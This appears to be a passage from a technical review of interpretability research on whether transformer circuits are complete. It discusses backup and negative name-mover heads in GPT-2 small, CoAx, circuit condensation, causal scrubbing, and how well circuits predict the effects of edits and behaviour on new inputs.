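However, the best result came from the heads in the last row, which are poor candidates for backups. They include only one of the eight documented backups. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and prevented these heads from responding, the logit difference fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.90 for the CoAx heads. A low D means the circuit's score falls by about the right amount, but the wrong components can also produce that result. Gong and colleagues say the same and use a second test to check whether the heads play the right role.

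In the second test, they ablated the name movers together with the selected heads, and compared the resulting logit difference with the one from ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The two differed on average by 0.99 for the CoAx heads, 1.71 for the heads in the last row, and 1.24 for random heads. CoAx tied for best with a variant that divides the two effects instead of subtracting them. But the match is far from exact, since 0.99 is more than a third of the intact network's logit difference of 2.57.

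D also doesn't measure any gap that exists before the ablation. A circuit that always scored 2 below the network would have a D of 0, because the ablation would lower both scores by the same amount. If contributions simply add up, D is 0 for every circuit that contains S, whatever else the circuit omits. D measures missing interactions well, but it has to be read together with a faithfulness score.

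This may matter for the figures in the table. Zeroing the name movers lowers the intact network's logit difference by 0.28. If the fall is similar under the mean ablation used for D, removing all the name movers from the primary circuit lowered its logit difference by at most about 0.75. That is a surprisingly small drop for a circuit with no backups, and suggests that the circuit scored well below 2.57 before they were removed.

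The evidence is weaker outside GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues tested eight other models on induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence. In all eight, ablating the four main induction heads along with ten heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than ablating the same four along with ten random heads. But ranking heads by individual effect did more damage than CoAx in three of the models, and one gradient-based method was slightly better than CoAx on average. The test also scores methods by damage, which is a poor guide to completeness. In the IOI experiment, the heads whose removal hurt accuracy most were furthest from reproducing the effect of removing the documented backups.

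### Compensation by opposing less

CoAx searches for components whose effect grows after an ablation. If a component compensates by opposing the answer less, its effect shrinks, so it gets a negative score. The responsive three-component network is an example, by this report's own calculation with a as the primary set and {a} as the circuit to complete.

| Component added to {a} | Size of its effect, a running | Size of its effect, a ablated | D after adding it |
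|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 0.9 |
| b | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| n | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Ablating a lowers the network's score by 2.1 and the circuit's by 3, so D is 0.9. Adding n to the circuit makes the two drops equal. But CoAx ranks n last because n's effect shrinks. It ranks b higher, with a score of zero, even though adding b doesn't reduce the difference.

GPT-2 small may have the same problem. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, the direct contribution of the 133 heads that are neither name movers nor documented backups rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. These heads include both negative name movers. The documented backups' contribution rose by 1.11, just under half of the combined increase.

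Gong and colleagues also tried ranking heads by how much their direct support for the right name rose after the ablation. This measure counts weaker opposition as a rise, and it repeatedly selected head 10.7. That is a mistake when looking for backups, since head 10.7 is not one, but the head probably belongs in a circuit that is supposed to respond to the loss of the name movers as the network does.

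## What a faithful but incomplete circuit explains

Wang and colleagues' naive circuit leaves out every negative and backup name mover, yet it matches GPT-2 small's average score about as well as their full circuit. Researchers disagree about whether the omission is a fault. Some want a circuit to show which parts of a network are enough for a task. Others want it to account for everything that affects the answer's score, including components that lower it. Still others doubt that a single subgraph is the right form of explanation when many components each contribute a little.

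### Parts that are enough for the task

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a circuit as the part of a network that is causally involved in increasing the target metric, so a component that lowers the metric doesn't belong in the circuit. Gao and Gao apply a similar standard when they call their 189-head circuit complete because the heads outside it no longer help.

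A circuit that only has to be sufficient can be small enough to check thoroughly. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains a network so that a behaviour fits into fewer edges. Each round ablates the lowest-ranked edges and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to reproduce the original network's output through the remaining edges. The procedure undoes any cut that reduces task accuracy or general language ability too much. Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller than EAP-IG circuits from the unmodified network in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

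Nineteen of these circuits were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of their edges, 5,952 subsets in all. Eleven had no smaller faithful subset. Seven of the other eight had one to three more edges than necessary. In the eighth, the worst case, the procedure kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

"Faithful" here means that accuracy drops by no more than 0.05. If an edge lowers the right answer's score relative to every alternative on every prompt, ablating it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the circuit stays faithful without it. An exactly minimal circuit therefore never contains such an edge, even if the original network uses it.

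The condensed circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small shows that a circuit can be sufficient to reproduce a model's output closely without being complete. It has 24 heads, including only 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues documented. A circuit with matched accuracy from the unmodified network has 61 heads, including 25 of the documented ones. Yet the condensed circuit matches the original model's output more closely, with a KL divergence of 0.056 compared with 0.50 for the larger circuit.

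This close match is weak evidence about how GPT-2 works, because Senthil Kumar trained the adapter to minimise this same divergence. He also tested the circuit's internals by swapping the information that, according to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads carry. If their account is right, the swap should flip the answer. The swap flipped the answer for 93.0% of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the circuit from the unmodified network, and 64.5% in the unmodified network itself. The published account of these heads fits the condensed circuit better than GPT-2, possibly because condensation removed other routes by which GPT-2 reaches the answer. Senthil Kumar claims only to have isolated a sufficient part of the published mechanism, which is consistent with these results.

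The strongest reply is that a subgraph can be sufficient for a task the network never performed. Researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, and reported that pruning them for narrow tasks yields small, readable circuits. A later replication on three simple tasks mostly confirmed this. But in that replication, pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit was right more than 95% of the time with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she".

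The replication also found nodes whose role changed with pruning. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full network. These findings count against the pruning procedure more than against training with sparse weights, because the procedure optimized for low task loss rather than agreement with the full network. The replication also used zero ablation, while the OpenAI researchers used mean ablation. Mean ablation gave much larger circuits in the replication, and these may have been more faithful.

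### Everything that affects the answer

Wang and colleagues took the wider view and included the negative and backup name movers in their circuit. Hanna and colleagues also keep edges with strong negative effects, but they define a circuit as the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the network. Keeping those edges can conflict with finding the smallest faithful subgraph. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that recover at least 85% of the network's performance. In the three-component network, the single-component circuit {a} meets this target but omits n.

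Mueller argues that researchers should look for causes that the usual tests miss. Most of these tests treat a component as a cause if ablating it changes the result, but this rule fails in two situations.

One is overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each would be enough alone. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same time. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so the rule implies that neither rock broke it. An OR gate in a network works the same way, so ablating one of its inputs does almost nothing.

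The other is preemption, where one cause takes effect and prevents another from doing so. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller gives the backup name movers as an example, since they copy the name when the name movers are missing.

Preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination because a researcher can start from the known components, as conditional co-ablation does. With overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from, so the researcher has to search over sets of components.

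It is unclear how often either situation occurs in language models. Gong and colleagues found that the backup name movers already contribute to the answer in the intact network, so they are not a clean case of preemption. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of separate causes in these networks usually add together, so each cause has some measurable effect.

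Mueller also answers the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, researchers will systematically miss the same kinds of mechanism.

As a remedy, Mueller proposes including a component if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if artificially activating it produces the behaviour. This would recover many backups. Taken literally, the criterion would still exclude opposing components, because ablating one strengthens the behaviour and activating one weakens it. To find every component that affects the answer, a researcher has to count both strengthening and weakening effects.

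The main difficulty with the wider view is deciding which components to include. Some components affect the output only through other components, and Mueller wants to keep at least some of these because they explain how the network builds its intermediate results. When Mueller traced a feature that helps a small Pythia model continue lists of numbers, the circuit included features for specific numbers and for increasing sequences, which help explain the behaviour. But it also included features that respond to numbered citations, which may only reflect the texts in the dataset. Mueller warns that a graph containing every such dependency would be too large to interpret.

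### Why agreement cannot settle the question

Even a much stricter test than the usual faithfulness score can accept an incomplete explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests hypotheses about what components represent as well as which ones matter. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm and matches its steps to components of the network. The test then makes two kinds of replacement:

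- A component that matches a step gets its activation from another input on which that step has the same value. For example, if a component is supposed to represent whether a number is above 3, its activation for 5 can be replaced by its activation for 8.
- A component that the hypothesis treats as unimportant gets its activation from a random input.

The test applies these replacements throughout the network. If the hypothesis is correct, the average loss should stay about the same. In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research's hypotheses recovered between 72% and 88% of the network's performance, and the most detailed one recovered the least. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, their first hypothesis recovered 35% and a refined version recovered 86%.

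Redwood Research warns that a false or incomplete hypothesis can still pass, and gives the negative name movers as one example. A network may use a rule that works only some of the time, such as copying a name, and use other components to suppress it. On prompts where the rule always works, those components only reduce performance. If the hypothesis ignores them, the rule seems to explain more of the performance than it does. The researcher may then not notice that the hypothesis also omits a helpful component. The circuit {a} has this problem, because omitting n hides most of the effect of omitting b.

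Their other example involves noise. Suppose two components always add the same random error to the output. If each error has a variance of 1, the combined error has a variance of 4. If the hypothesis treats the components as unrelated, the test may take their activations from different inputs. The errors are then independent, and the combined variance falls to 2. This makes the altered network more accurate than the real one, and the gain can offset the loss from something the hypothesis has left out.

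Errors can also cancel across inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that adds up a list of numbers and mistakenly adds 2 to the total. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1. A false hypothesis claims that the program ignores this last number, so the test replaces it at random:

| Change to the last number | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
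| From 1 to −1 | 25% | 0 |
| From −1 to 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is 2, the same as the original program's, so the false hypothesis passes. Random answers have an average error of 6, so the task is hard enough to reveal a mistake.

Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis, choosing the ones that change the result most. The intact network scores 3.5 and the circuit {a} scores 3.0, but an adversary could restore b, which raises the circuit's score to 5.0. If adding a component that the network uses makes the match worse, the earlier match depended on errors that cancelled out.

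Several explanations can also agree with the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Many of its subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers also found several ways to interpret the neurons in any one of these circuits as logic gates.

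They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out each step. They changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether their outputs still matched. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each with more than one set of neurons.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so perfect agreement is easier there than across a language model's whole vocabulary. But larger models can have the same problem, since Makou and colleagues found different circuits that worked equally well in Pythia models. Someone who wants any sufficient set of parts can use any of these circuits, but agreement with the network doesn't show which one matches the computation the network performs.

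Comparing a circuit with random ones doesn't remove this difficulty. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs (2024)* turns three requirements into statistical tests: a circuit should approximate the model's performance, contain all the information critical to the task, and be as small as possible. In some of the tests, the researcher chooses the standard the circuit has to meet. For example, the null hypothesis could be that the circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits, and the researcher rejects it if a sample of random circuits makes it sufficiently unlikely.

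Such a test makes it harder to mistake an ordinary result for a special one, but the outcome depends on the measure. Gao and Gao's 189-head circuit scores higher on the task than random heads do, but its margin is no closer to the intact model's. We can't tell from the statistics which comparison matters.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, was later more pessimistic. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model, and that interpretability research won't be able to. He recommends judging methods that use a network's internals by how well they work on practical tasks. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar option, accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict or control the network. They also consider stricter criteria for people who think an explanation should be unique.

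### When many components share the work

A circuit normally divides components into those inside and those outside. Mueller points out that researchers make this division by applying a threshold to effects of many sizes. This can lose information about how components act together. For example, most of Gao and Gao's brakes have little effect alone but a large effect together.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ask whether a single list of units describes a task well. They studied six tasks in five models. They scored units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves attribution between layers. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples.

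They measured consistency, which is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They also measured specificity, which is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task when they ablate that task's circuit than when they ablate another task's.

| Units | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
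| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs vary little between examples, but they also vary little between unrelated tasks. Circuits of neurons are more task-specific, but few of their neurons recur across examples. Li and Subramani therefore raise the possibility of replacing the fixed subgraph with a "soft" one that varies with the input.

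Some of this variation may come from the scoring methods rather than the network. On a scale where 1 means identical circuits, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Li and Subramani also point out that shared components aren't necessarily a defect of the method, because networks may reuse general-purpose parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLPs.

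Interactions between edges are another reason to report more than a list of them. Senthil Kumar ablated every pair of edges in 48 condensed circuits, and every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects. In the larger circuits from unmodified networks, typically no single-edge ablation lowered accuracy by 0.05 or more. A list of the edges in such a circuit gives little information about how they produce the answer together.

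The alternative is to report each component's effect with its sign, along with the interactions between components. An example is the three-component network when n responds to the other two components, with n = −0.3(a + b).

| What is ablated | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| a | −2.1 |
| b | −1.4 |
| n | +1.5 |
| a and n together, beyond their separate effects | −0.9 |
| b and n together, beyond their separate effects | −0.6 |

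These five numbers are enough to calculate the score of every possible circuit, because the other interactions are zero. For the circuit {a}, b and n are off, so the change is −1.4 + 1.5 − 0.6 = −0.5 and the score is 3.0. The table shows that b helps, n opposes, and n opposes less when a or b is missing, while no single subgraph shows all of this.

The strongest objection is that real networks have too many interactions to report. Senthil Kumar's version of GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges, which form about 2.1 million pairs, and his version of Qwen3-4B has 43,993 edges, which form almost a billion. These counts exclude larger groups of edges. Researchers have to choose which interactions to measure, and a circuit is one way to choose. Condensation makes the task manageable by changing the network, so it reveals the interactions in the changed network.

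A table of signed effects can show that a circuit is missing a component, but it doesn't explain how that component produces its effect. For example, ablation showed that head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary", but McDougall and colleagues had to study the head's attention and weights to find that it suppresses copying.

### What an edit will change

A researcher who wants to remove one behaviour from a model might edit the components in that behaviour's circuit. Li and Subramani's results suggest that this can damage other behaviours too, because circuits of heads and MLPs are barely specific to one task.

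They also compared pairs of tasks and ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's. Even these ablations usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit was targeted. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. Neuron-level circuits were generally better targets, but ablating the one for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

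These ablation experiments don't test model editing directly. Li and Subramani think the results may matter for methods that edit whole weight matrices, but say the results apply less directly to methods that change particular directions in a network's activations. They and Mueller cite earlier evidence that the components with the largest causal effects are not necessarily the best places to edit. Mueller suggests that causes missed by ablation might be part of the reason, but doesn't test this.

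An edit can also have less effect than a circuit suggests because other components compensate for it. For example, GPT-2 small kept most of its score on the indirect object identification (IOI) task when its three name mover heads were ablated.

### What happens on new inputs

Some small circuits help predict a model's behaviour on inputs that researchers did not use to find them. Senthil Kumar tested whether condensed circuits could predict which questions the original model would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the condensed circuits scored a median of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the unmodified network. But the test questions were the same kind as those used to find the circuits.

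The replication of the weight-sparse work tested a different kind of input. Its prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the correct continuation was the pronoun for the first name, here "him". The prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could produce the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by using the opposite of the second name's gender.

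The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that did the task well on the original prompts. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, counting only "him" and "her". Many of the circuits gave it close to zero. They had apparently learned to choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, which the full model can't have been relying on. Others among the 77 did generalise.

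Mueller recommends testing circuits on datasets that differ from the original in controlled ways. For the pronoun circuits, changing the gender of one name was enough to reveal the difference.
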